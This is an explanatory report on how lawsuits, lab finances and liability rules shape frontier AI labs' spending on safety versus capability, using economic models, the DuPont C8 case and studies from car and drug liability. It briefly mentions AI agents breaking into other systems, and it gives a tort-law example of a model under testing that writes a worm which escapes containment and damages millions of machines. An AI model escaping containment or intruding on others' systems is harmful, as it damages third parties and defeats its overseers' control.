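# How Large Legal Liabilities Shift AI Labs' Resources Between Safety Work and Competitive Capability

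## The lawsuits AI labs face and the money they have to meet them

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Authors, music publishers, bereaved families, state governments and a former co-founder have sued some of them, in one case for $150 billion. Suits this large can change how a company spends. A drug maker that fears damages may test a product for longer, drop it, or avoid running the study that would reveal a side effect. An AI lab has a similar choice between putting its money, staff and computing power into safety work or into competitive capability. Safety work is anything that makes its models less likely to cause harm, and competitive capability is anything that helps it win customers or lead rivals, such as stronger models, more computing power and faster releases.

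A company's exposure is the damages, fines and legal costs it might have to pay for claims that no court has yet decided. Whether a large exposure moves a lab toward safety work depends a good deal on what the claim is about and how much money the lab has to meet it.

### How a claim becomes a cost

A US civil suit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts, the legal grounds and often a sum of money, which is not binding on anyone. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the law gives no remedy even if every alleged fact is true. A dismissal can end the case early. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal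 of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

If the case survives, discovery follows. Each side must hand over relevant internal documents, and employees testify under oath. Privilege, which protects certain communications with lawyers, lets them withhold some material. Discovery involves large legal fees and a lot of staff time, but its effect on the evidence a jury will later see matters more. An email in which an engineer warned of a danger can turn an accident into a case for punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss and usually require knowing or reckless conduct. Requests to preserve evidence can arrive before anyone sues. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

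When many people have the same complaint, a few of them can ask the judge to certify a class, so that one case decides everyone's claim. Certification increases the amount a defendant could lose, most clearly in copyright cases, because US law lets copyright owners collect statutory damages without proving any loss. These damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but can reach $150,000 if the infringement was willful. An author with one book can therefore win at most $150,000, while a class holding a million works could win between $750 million and $150 billion. Most boards would settle rather than let a jury decide an amount that large.

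Many defendants settle at this point. A judge must approve a class settlement before the class members receive any money. If the defendant doesn't settle, the case goes to trial. The judge may reduce the jury's award, and the loser can appeal, which often adds a year or more. A defendant that appeals usually posts a bond to stop the winner from collecting during the appeal. Several years can pass between the complaint and the payment.

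Companies also record legal losses late. Under US accounting rules, a company must set aside a reserve once a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. If it can only estimate a range, and no figure in the range is more likely than the others, it records the lowest. It discloses a "reasonably possible" loss only in a note to the accounts, and it need not disclose a remote one. Suppose a lab's lawyers see a 30 percent chance of having to pay $10 billion. The expected cost is $3 billion, but the reserve is zero because 30 percent is not "probable". A lab's managers may therefore be reacting to exposure that does not appear as a figure in its accounts.

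### The main claims in December 2026

Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. That leaves plaintiffs having to show that a lab was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, when norms of reasonable care in the field are still forming. Copyright owners, however, need not prove carelessness, and state attorneys general can rely on consumer-protection statutes that forbid misleading claims.

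The claims against the labs, with the amounts where anyone has put a figure on them, are roughly these:

- Copyright. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors at least $1.5 billion over pirated books, one of the first settlements among dozens of such suits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025). Music publishers have sued the company twice. Their first suit covers around 500 works, which at the willful rate comes to $75 million at most. They expect the second to be one of the largest US copyright cases outside class actions, as Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* recounts.
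- Deaths and injuries. Dozens of private suits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, violence or delusions. Juries would set the damages case by case, so the total is open.
- State consumer-protection suits. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming without foundation that its products were safe, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, set out. Florida had sued in June. The nearest benchmark is the $18 billion that Meta agreed to in August to settle claims from nearly every state over teenagers and social media, which Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, describes.
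- Agents that break into other systems. An agent is an AI system that acts on websites, accounts and other software by itself. The state complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa added a separate count over how the company tests autonomous agents. These claims have no price yet.
- Regulatory fines. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, which puts the ceiling for a fine in 2026 at about $390 million.
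- Founders and rivals. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it and its chief executive Sam Altman for $150 billion over its move away from its nonprofit origins. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reports.

The largest demand failed at trial, while settling consumer-protection claims of the kind OpenAI now faces cost Meta $18 billion. The amounts demanded in complaints are a poor guide to what labs will pay. The Meta settlement doesn't predict what OpenAI will pay either. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out that 42 attorneys general backed the states' 2023 litigation against Meta, a much larger group than the one behind the October suits. Still, the settlement shows how large this type of claim can become once most states join.

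Copyright exposure is uncertain for a different reason. The blog post *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) highlights Anthropic's statement to investors, in its share prospectus, that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright doctrine applies to training AI models. A ruling for the labs would eliminate much of this exposure at once, while a ruling against them would apply to nearly every model they have trained, and the amount they owe would then be calculated per work.

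### What the labs own

Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, before listing its shares on the stock market. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as showing that the company had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion on hand. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the listing had brought in $91.6 billion and a private sale of shares to chip and cloud companies another $26.0 billion, both before fees. Together with the $131 billion, that makes about $249 billion, less whatever the company has spent since it drew up the October figures.

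In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). Most of that loss involved no spending. Anthropic had to revalue notes that convert into shares as the value of its shares rose, and Mowshowitz attributes the first half's loss of about $80 billion to this. Operating losses over the nine months were under $1.3 billion, based on the quarterly figures in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

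OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026*, the company told The Wall Street Journal that it ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, and it expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that investors put in another $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The $11 billion would cover about three months of spending at the 2026 rate.

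Both companies have promised their suppliers far more than they own. Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing power and spread over about two decades, were roughly $800 billion in the October prospectus and $895.4 billion in the version it filed a week later. OpenAI's commitments are an estimated $750 billion through 2030. Spread evenly over four years, that would be nearly $190 billion a year, while OpenAI projects revenue of $105 billion for 2027. OpenAI had no debt in June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*), but a company without debt may still need all its cash for other commitments. A plaintiff who wins against either lab competes with chip and cloud suppliers for the same cash.

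The table compares three of the sums above with that money. Only the $1.5 billion is a cost that one of the two labs took on; the other two are included to show scale.

| Sum | Share of Anthropic's $249 billion | Share of OpenAI's $130 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.5 billion (Anthropic's settlement with authors) | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| $18 billion (Meta's settlement with the states) | 7% | 14% |
| $150 billion (Musk's failed demand) | 60% | 115% |

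An exposure like the $1.5 billion in the top row is small. Anthropic earned that much revenue about every eight days in the third quarter of 2026. An $18 billion bill would be painful. It equals almost five months of OpenAI's cash burn, and managers would have to take the money from research or computing contracts, or raise it from new investors. A bill like the $150 billion in the last row could ruin a lab, and OpenAI could not pay it out of what it holds.

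It could in principle sell shares, since the sum is only 12 percent of its valuation. Anthropic could raise even more this way, since its listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). But investors set these valuations before any such verdict. Even with no such verdict against it, OpenAI was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round in December 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (2026).

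A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, so it has no financial reason to care about the part it cannot pay for. AI labs could become judgment-proof. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Google's and Meta's AI labs belong to advertising businesses that took in more than $400 billion and $200 billion respectively in 2025. Meta's $18 billion settlement came to about 9 percent of one year's revenue. The same amount would be about half of the $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI expects in 2026. A rule that imposes the same damages on every lab therefore puts much more financial pressure on some labs than on others.

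### Past conduct, future conduct and three responses

A liability's effect on a lab's spending depends partly on its size and partly on whether the conduct behind it has already happened. A lab cannot reduce its liability for past conduct by being more careful now. Once it has downloaded a pirated book, hiring more safety researchers does not reduce what it owes the author. Liability for future conduct, however, depends on how careful the lab is from now on. If a lab releases an agent next spring, better testing this winter lowers the chance that the agent breaks into someone's computer and the lab has to pay damages.

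Lawsuits often involve both liability for past harm and the prospect of liability for future harm. A family's claim over a death concerns something that has already happened, but the chatbot is still on sale, so the lab can also use the suit to estimate what it could owe for the next death. Copyright claims over old training data mostly concern past conduct. Claims over agents have more bearing on future liability, since labs are giving agents more access every month. A headline total that combines all these claims is a poor guide to incentives, because past and future liability give managers different reasons to act.

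People who think about large legal exposure expect a lab to respond in one of three ways. The hopeful one is that the lab becomes more cautious, comparing the cost of a precaution with the damages it would avoid and funding more safety work. This can happen only if the lab is liable for future conduct and solvent enough to care about paying.

Lawsuits could also make labs more secretive. A test that uncovers a danger creates a record that plaintiffs can obtain in discovery and show to a jury. A lab might therefore run fewer such tests, route them through lawyers in the hope that privilege will protect the results, or publish less of what it finds.

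The last is racing for revenue. A lab with a large fixed bill may try to pay it by selling more and releasing models sooner. If the bill is big enough to ruin the company, its owners may also gamble, since they keep any winnings and have little left to lose. Slow courts make this easier, because a suit filed today may not require any cash until several model generations later.

A company can do all of these at once, for example by adding parental controls to its chatbot, telling engineers to copy lawyers on worrying emails, and raising its sales targets in the same quarter.

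### Why the shift is hard to measure

Yearly figures for each lab's spending on safety work, before and after it was sued, would help show which response dominates. No frontier lab regularly publishes the share of its staff, money and computing power that goes to safety work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September 2026 that labs report how they allocate computing power, and gave the company's own numbers. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development computing during the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The figure covers only research computing, for one week at one company, which decided for itself what counted as safety. If research took half of all Anthropic's computing power and serving customers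 took the rest, safety work would be 3 percent of the total. The figure also leaves out salaries, outside grants and the cost of delaying a release.

In August 2026, around the time it paused some frontier training, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent, because it measures an added cost on top of other work, while Anthropic's is a share of a research budget.

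Even with good data, a lab's safety spending can rise by one measure and fall by another. Suppose a lab spends 6 percent of a $10 billion research budget on safety work, and two years later spends 5 percent of a $30 billion budget. Its safety spending has risen from $600 million to $1.5 billion, but the share has fallen. Labs grow so quickly that this will happen often. It is also unclear what counts as safety work. For example, a filter that blocks hacking instructions prevents harm, but it also makes the model easier to sell to a bank.

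*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra safety research can use computing taken from capability research, which delays new capabilities, or from customers, which does not. In one version of the model, going at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Shifting computing from customers to safety research early lowers that chance to 51 percent, and the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions. Because serving customers earns money, a lab that needs cash for damages has a reason to protect the computing it uses for them, and may cut both kinds of research to do so. That change would not show in the balance between safety and capability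 research.

Labs also have a legal reason to keep quiet about their budgets, since a public pledge they fail to meet can become evidence against them. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse OpenAI of keeping up a façade of safety and cite, among other evidence, its unfulfilled pledge to give a larger share of its computing power to safety research.

Finally, lawsuits rarely arrive without other pressures, so a change that follows a suit may have another cause. On 3 December 2026, seven weeks after the eight states sued, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told staff to put near-term revenue first and to plan around six months instead of two years. In the memo, which Constantin describes, he cited the scrutiny that comes with going public. News that revenue had fallen nearly 20 percent short of target came out the same day. OpenAI would probably have wanted more revenue that month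 even if nobody had sued it.

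## How expected damages change what a lab spends on precautions

The hope that lawsuits make labs safer rests on a short calculation that economists have used to study accident law since the 1970s. It shows how much a lab should spend on precautions given its potential liability, and why a very large liability may lead it to spend hardly more than a moderate one would.

### The basic calculation

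Let x be what a lab spends on precautions before it releases a model, p(x) the chance that the model then causes a serious accident, and L the damages the lab would pay. The lab's expected cost is x + p(x)L. A lab that cares only about money chooses x to minimize this sum, so it keeps spending until another dollar of precautions saves less than a dollar of expected damages.

As an invented example, suppose that a lab that spends x on precautions has an accident with probability p(x) = 0.02e^(−x/0.5), with all amounts in billions of dollars. Without precautions the chance of an accident is 2 percent, and every $350 million or so of spending halves the remaining risk. If an accident would cost the lab L, its total expected cost, x + p(x)L, is smallest at x = 0.5 ln(0.04L). When L is $100 billion, the lab should spend about $690 million, which lowers the chance of an accident to 0.5 percent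 and the total expected cost from $2 billion to $1.19 billion.

If the damages are $25 billion or less, the lab spends nothing on precautions, because even at $25 billion the first dollar spent reduces expected damages by only one dollar, and every later dollar reduces them by less. Above $25 billion, spending rises slowly. An increase in damages from $100 billion to $1,000 billion adds only $1.15 billion of spending, because the lab has already bought the precautions that reduce the risk most.

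L is the amount the lab expects to pay, which can be far less than the harm. Suppose an accident does $100 billion of harm, but the lab expects to lose half of the resulting claims and to pay five years later. At a 10 percent discount rate, the expected damages have a present value of $31 billion, and the lab's best spending on precautions drops from $690 million to about $110 million. If the courts take ten years, the present value is $19 billion and the lab's best choice is to spend nothing on precautions.

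All this assumes strict liability. Under negligence, if courts set the standard of reasonable care at $690 million, a lab that meets it owes no damages, while a lab that spends less faces a total expected cost of at least $1.19 billion. So the lab spends enough to meet the standard and no more. In practice, no lab knows where courts will set the standard, and some may spend extra to make sure they meet it.

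### When the damages exceed what the owners can lose

The economist Steven Shavell worked out in 1986 what happens when the injurer cannot pay. If the most that the owners can lose, A, is less than L, then A replaces L. The table shows the result for an accident that causes $1,000 billion of harm.

| Most the owners can lose | Best spending on care | Chance of an accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $25 billion | 0 | 2% |
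| $131 billion | $0.83 billion | 0.38% |
| $249 billion | $1.15 billion | 0.20% |
| $1,000 billion or more | $1.84 billion | 0.05% |

Anthropic had $131 billion in funds before its November share sales and $249 billion after them. A lab with $131 billion to lose spends about $1 billion less on precautions than a lab that could pay damages in full. The expected harm to everyone else rises from $0.5 billion to $3.8 billion.

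Shavell also showed that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability does. Under negligence, the last dollar of care needed to meet the court's standard frees a lab from liability, while under strict liability that dollar only makes an accident slightly less likely. Suppose a court would require the full $1.84 billion of care. A lab with $131 billion at stake would still deliberately spend less, because spending $0.83 billion and risking the rest has a total expected cost of only $1.33 billion. But a lab with $368 billion at stake would meet the standard, even though it could pay little more than a third of the harm.

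Possible bankruptcy can also cause too much precaution, as the economist T. Randolph Beard showed in 1990, because victims can't collect money that a failing firm has already spent on care. Suppose a lab owns $100 billion and has a 50 percent chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $12 billion would lower the chance to 40 percent. It would prevent only $10 billion of expected harm, so it would cost society more than it saves. The owners would still want it, because it raises the expected value of what they keep from $50 billion (a 50 percent chance of keeping $100 billion) to $52.8 billion (a 60 percent chance of keeping $88 billion). Victims would bear part of the cost, since after an accident they could collect only $88 billion instead of $100 billion.

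Beard's effect is large only when ruin is likely, as it would be for a lab that expected to lose a ruinous case. In the example with a 2 percent risk, the effect makes each dollar of care at most two cents cheaper for the owners, so the best level of spending hardly changes.

#### Cash or market value

The result depends heavily on what counts as A. A court can collect cash quickly, but the owners can lose the entire value of their shares, which includes the profits investors expect from future models. By that measure, OpenAI, at $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic, at $1.5 trillion, both have more than $1 trillion to lose and should spend the full $1.84 billion. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, also put the limit at a company's capitalization, beyond which damages give it no further financial reason to take care.

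Market value is the better measure of what owners stand to lose, but much of it could vanish before any court rules. Customers may leave after a terrible accident, and a government may order the lab to stop. Suppose the accident alone cuts a lab's value from $1,500 billion to $300 billion. Damages can then take only the remaining $300 billion. The prospect of losing market value would lead the lab to spend $1.94 billion on precautions even if nobody could sue it. Liability adds only $0.11 billion, bringing the total to $2.05 billion, so little of the owners' strong incentive to be careful comes from the law.

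The calculation based only on cash applies to a lab whose owners could keep its other assets out of victims' reach. If the researchers and models can move to a new company, and courts allow it, victims can collect only the money in the old company's bank account.

### Debts for past conduct

A fixed debt D, such as a settlement over books that a lab downloaded years ago, raises the expected cost to x + p(x)L + D. Since D is the same whatever the lab does now, the best x does not change. A lab that faces $100 billion in damages for a future accident should spend $690 million on care whether it owes nothing, $1.5 billion or $15 billion for its past conduct.

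This stops being true when the debt is large compared with what the lab owns. For example, if a lab with $131 billion to lose faces a possible $100 billion accident, a past debt of $60 billion leaves it $71 billion to lose, and its best spending on precautions falls to $520 million. A debt of $106 billion leaves it $25 billion to lose, and it spends nothing on precautions.

A lab that is short of cash can cut its spending on precautions even when it could still pay for an accident. Suppose investors will not lend to it, and every dollar it spends on precautions forces it to give up $1.50 in value from other projects. It then spends $490 million on precautions instead of $690 million. Heavy debts may also lead a firm to turn down worthwhile investments (debt overhang) or to gamble (risk-shifting).

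### Why a race raises the price of caution

So far we have assumed that the lab has no rivals. If it does, the main cost of a precaution may be the delay it causes. Suppose that delaying a release for more safety testing would cost the lab $2 billion in revenue and lower its chance of winning a $200 billion market by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of another $20 billion. The extra testing would cut the risk of a serious accident from 5 percent to 1 percent.

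A lab that delays alone gives up $22 billion to reduce the risk by 4 percentage points. It delays only if it would bear more than $550 billion in damages, because 4 percent of $550 billion is $22 billion. If a binding rule delays every lab by the same amount, no lab falls behind, so each loses only $2 billion. Damages of $50 billion are then enough to make the delay worthwhile.

Making every lab equally liable does not have the same effect as the rule. Suppose two labs would each owe $300 billion for an accident, so that a delay saves either of them $12 billion in expected damages. The table shows one lab's gain or loss, in billions of dollars, compared with both labs releasing early.

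| | Rival delays | Rival releases early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab delays | +10 | −10 |
| Lab releases early | +20 | 0 |

The lab is $10 billion better off releasing early, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both release early, although each would gain $10 billion if both delayed. Equal liability adds $12 billion to each lab's cost of releasing early, but a lab that releases first still takes $20 billion from the other. For any damages between $50 billion and $550 billion, both labs would release early unless a rule forced them to wait, and both would welcome such a rule.

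In principle, higher damages could close this gap. But $550 billion is more than either Anthropic or OpenAI holds in cash, though less than their market values. A larger market also raises the threshold. If the market were worth $1 trillion, a lab acting alone would delay only if it stood to lose $2.55 trillion, which exceeds the value of both companies on any measure.

The 10 points matter more than any other number in this example. If many customers prefer a lab with a good safety record, waiting might lose it only 2 points, and the threshold for a lab acting alone falls to $150 billion. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect pressure in the other direction, because one company's irresponsible practices would weaken the others' incentives to be careful. Few rules bind all the labs at once. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that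 most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

### When competition raises safety spending

Competition among the businesses that use AI models can have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers the agencies' costs, but it occasionally gives unqualified legal advice or says something offensive, and the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by buying extra training data.

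The agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, which does little for the group. The provider tends to spend too little because its safety work helps every agency, but it gets back only part of the benefit through the access fees it negotiates with each of them. Fiercer competition can also reduce overall safety spending by shrinking the profits that make it worthwhile.

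In the main version of Tsoy's model, only the agencies pay for accidents. In an appendix, Tsoy makes the provider liable too. Safety spending depends on the profit margin on each use of the AI model multiplied by the accident costs that extra safety data could prevent. The new liability raises spending directly by increasing those preventable costs. But it also lowers spending by cutting the margin, because everyone sells less and has less to gain from a safer product.

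Which effect is larger depends on how much of the new liability the provider can avoid by being careful. Suppose the margin is 0.50 and the preventable accident cost is 0.010, so their product is 0.0050. Liability that adds 0.002 of preventable cost raises the product to 0.0060, and safety spending goes up. If the same law also adds an unavoidable charge of 0.10 per use, the margin falls to 0.40 and the product to 0.0048, slightly below the original 0.0050. A copyright royalty on every use of a model would be a charge of this kind, unlike a one-off settlement, which doesn't change the margin on later sales.

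Tsoy also considers a regulator that moves part of the existing liability from the provider's customers, the agencies, to the provider without adding any. Safety spending and profits stay the same because the provider passes the cost back to the agencies through higher fees. A law that names the lab as the liable party may therefore do less than its supporters hope, at least where the lab's customers already pay for the same accidents.

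Tsoy studies frequent, smaller errors that become rarer with more training data, and leaves out catastrophic risks. He also assumes that accident costs are small compared with profit margins, so nobody in the model goes bankrupt. His results are therefore more useful for analyzing chatbots that give bad advice than an agent that shuts down a hospital network.

### The case for tort law

Defenders of tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone has injured them, know about most of these problems. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe its role in governing frontier AI as important but "subsidiary", and say they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. They defend tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives and as a supplement afterwards.

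They first argue that tort law already applies. Every company has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property, and victims can sue without new legislation. In their example, researchers testing a model's abilities ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment measures and damages millions of machines. They think the company could be liable under existing law for careless development.

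They also think courts can keep up with a changing technology in ways that regulators cannot. A regulator has to write its rules before the harm happens, usually with less technical knowledge than the companies it oversees, while a court judges after a specific accident whether the company did enough. A company that wants to weaken the law also has to influence courts in fifty states, which is harder than influencing one agency.

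Liability can affect the race between labs by turning voluntary safety practices into something closer to rules. Courts treat a failure to follow common safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, so once most labs run a certain test, a lab that skips it becomes much easier to sue, even if no regulation requires the test.

This helps a little in the example above. If courts came to treat the safety delay as reasonable care, a lab that waited would owe nothing for an accident, while a lab that rushed would face the full 5 percent risk of owing damages. Waiting would then save 5 percent of the damages instead of 4, and the threshold for a lab acting alone would fall from $550 billion to $440 billion, which is still very high. The delay also has to become common practice before courts can rely on it, and that is hardest when the first lab to adopt it falls behind its competitors.

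Van der Merwe and colleagues concede several limits. If a criminal uses AI to steal a woman's bank login, she may never learn that AI was involved, and so never sue the developer. Judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they consider full liability unfair. The effect of liability also depends on how each company estimates the risk, so the labs most eager to release may be those that most underestimate the danger. In the first example, a lab that faces $100 billion in damages but believes the risk is a fifth of its true size spends nothing on precautions. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that strict liability could discourage useful AI, since a developer pays for the harm its AI does but collects only part of the benefit.

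These objections are manageable when victims can trace the harm and the lab can pay for it. That description fits a chatbot that encourages a suicide or an agent that empties a bank account fairly well, provided the victim or the family finds out what happened, but it doesn't fit an accident that kills thousands of people.

### DuPont's decision to keep releasing C8

We can test this reasoning with real numbers from a decision by the chemical company DuPont, which used a chemical called C8, or PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 1984 DuPont knew that C8 was toxic and built up in human blood, and its employees had quietly collected tap water nearby and found the chemical in it. In May of that year, executives met to consider three options. They could stop using C8, which would put $100 million to $200 million in yearly profits at risk, build an incinerator for about $1 million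 and run it for another $1 million a year, or carry on as before. They chose to carry on, and then more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales (2017), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used company documents from later lawsuits to work out whether this decision made financial sense. They put the cost of the incinerator at $18.8 million in 1984 value, including future running costs, and the harm to the health of about 70,000 people living nearby at $350 million. Shapira and Zingales (2026), a revised version of the paper, raised the health estimate to $369 million. The incinerator was clearly worth building for society, even though both health estimates leave out all damage to the environment.

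DuPont eventually paid a little over $1.1 billion in publicly known settlements, fines and medical monitoring. Most of this came more than twenty years after the meeting, including the largest part, a $670 million settlement in 2017. The authors calculate that, at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8 percent, all these payments were worth only about $100 million at the time of the decision. For shareholders, the incinerator therefore paid for itself only if the chance of getting caught was above 19 percent, which is its $18.8 million cost divided by $100 million.

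The delay accounts for most of this result. At that interest rate, the $670 million settlement was worth about $31 million in 1984. If DuPont had expected to pay the same $1.1 billion immediately, the incinerator would have been worth building whenever the chance of getting caught was above 2 percent.

Nobody knows how likely DuPont's executives thought exposure was. Shapira and Zingales argue that they probably put the chance below 19 percent, because exposure took several unlikely events. The farmers who first sued found an experienced corporate defense lawyer through a family connection. DuPont's own lawyers wrote frank emails without realizing that plaintiffs could obtain them. West Virginia's courts, unlike those in most states, accepted medical monitoring claims from people who were not yet ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers then used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to take part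 in a health study, which linked C8 to six diseases. If these four events were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, all four would happen only about 6 percent of the time.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the 6 percent is the chance of being caught in only one of the ways DuPont could have been. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the US Environmental Protection Agency let chemical companies report risks late without facing full penalties. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Companies had evidently been withholding a lot of information with little consequence.

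The executives may also have underestimated the danger of C8. A memo on the meeting recorded a consensus that low, long-term exposure was not a health hazard. But according to the same memo, the decision depended on the company's image and liability, and the legal and medical departments were expected to favor eliminating C8 entirely. The executives knew about the legal risk and still declined to spend about $1 million a year.

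DuPont could easily have paid damages, but liability failed because payment was unlikely and far in the future. Some AI harms are much easier to detect than exposure to C8, a chemical DuPont's neighbors had never heard of. A bereaved family can read the chat logs, for example, and OpenAI has itself admitted the Hugging Face incident. The delay before payment may also be shorter, though it could still span several generations of models.

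DuPont is a single case, and Shapira and Zingales do not claim to know how common such decisions are. They picked DuPont because a respected company with a long-term outlook seemed unlikely to behave this way. DuPont has since spun off the division responsible for C8, which could make it harder for later victims to collect from the parent company.

### What verdicts cost car makers

The 19 percent figure leaves out any damage to DuPont's reputation. If a lost lawsuit also drives away customers and investors, a company has more reason to take care than the damages alone provide. Garber and Adams (1998), in *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts*, looked for this effect among car makers, using verdicts from 1985 to 1996 in cases where people blamed a defect for their injuries.

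To study sales, they took 61 verdicts against manufacturers, made two forecasts of how many vehicles of the model would have sold in the following month, and compared these with actual sales. Sales fell short of the two forecasts by about 2 percent and 1 percent on average, but the forecasts were often off by much more than that. To study share prices, they compared each company's return over the two trading days after a verdict with the return expected from the wider market's movement. The 64 verdicts against American manufacturers were followed by an average gain of 0.1 percent, and the 116 verdicts in their favor by an average loss of 0.2 percent. Both changes are close to zero and in the opposite direction from what we would expect if losing a case hurt a company's share price.

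These tests could easily have missed a moderate effect. With so few verdicts and such noisy sales, the first forecast is compatible with a drop of up to about 8 percent. The average award was $13 million, but a car company's market value routinely moved by hundreds of millions of dollars in two days, so the share price test could not have detected a loss the size of the award. It can only rule out an average loss of more than about $115 million. Investors may also have anticipated many of the verdicts or expected appeals to reduce the awards.

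The largest awards may be different. Between $25 million and $75 million, each additional $1 million in damages was associated with a further $20 million fall in the company's market value. Investors could have expected more verdicts to follow a large one, but the pattern depends almost entirely on four verdicts above $50 million. The largest award in the sample coincided with a rise in the company's share price.

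Garber and Adams warn against applying their results on car verdicts to drugs and chemicals, where one verdict can affect thousands of similar claims. The same caution applies to AI labs. A single family's case against OpenAI may resemble a car case, but investors learn much more about what the company will owe from a verdict in the first of dozens of similar suits, or in a class action over a million books.

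The study measures what verdicts cost a company, not how much the company then spends on safety. Managers may react more strongly than the costs justify. Garber and Adams point to psychological research showing that people overestimate how often vivid events happen, and to interviews in which executives described risk in terms of the worst case. They suspect that a few notorious lawsuits influence car makers more than ordinary verdicts do. But they doubt that all of the resulting caution is useful, since companies sometimes lose even when they acted sensibly. They compare product liability to a "lawn rake" that hits good and bad decisions alike. If lab executives think the same way, a frightening demand could lead them to spend more on precautions than the formula predicts, though not necessarily on the ones that prevent the most harm.

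## How drug, vaccine and device makers changed their research when sued

Medicine offers better evidence than the car industry on what companies do after being sued. Device makers patent their inventions and file an application with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for most new products, so economists can count patents and applications before and after a wave of lawsuits. Some companies responded with safer designs, while others did less research or stopped selling the product.

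### When liability raises research spending

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that low to moderate liability costs increased the share of sales that American manufacturers spent on research and development, while very high costs reduced it. A firm with average liability costs spent 15 percent more on research than it otherwise would have, for example 4.6 percent of its sales instead of 4 percent.

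*The Link between Liability Reforms and Productivity* (Campbell, Kessler and Shepherd, 1998) explains why liability can either encourage or discourage research. Liability makes research more valuable if new technology lets a firm make its product safer at lower cost, but less attractive if novelty makes the product's risks harder to control.

An invented formula illustrates this reversal. Suppose that liability costs of L percent of sales change a firm's research spending by 20L − 5L² percent. Compared with no liability, research spending is 15 percent higher at L = 1, peaks at 20 percent higher at L = 2, falls back to 15 percent higher at L = 3, and is 25 percent lower at L = 5. A firm at L = 3 still spends more on research than it would without liability, but any further increase in liability would reduce that spending. The average effect of liability is therefore a poor guide to how a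 firm already facing heavy claims would respond to more.

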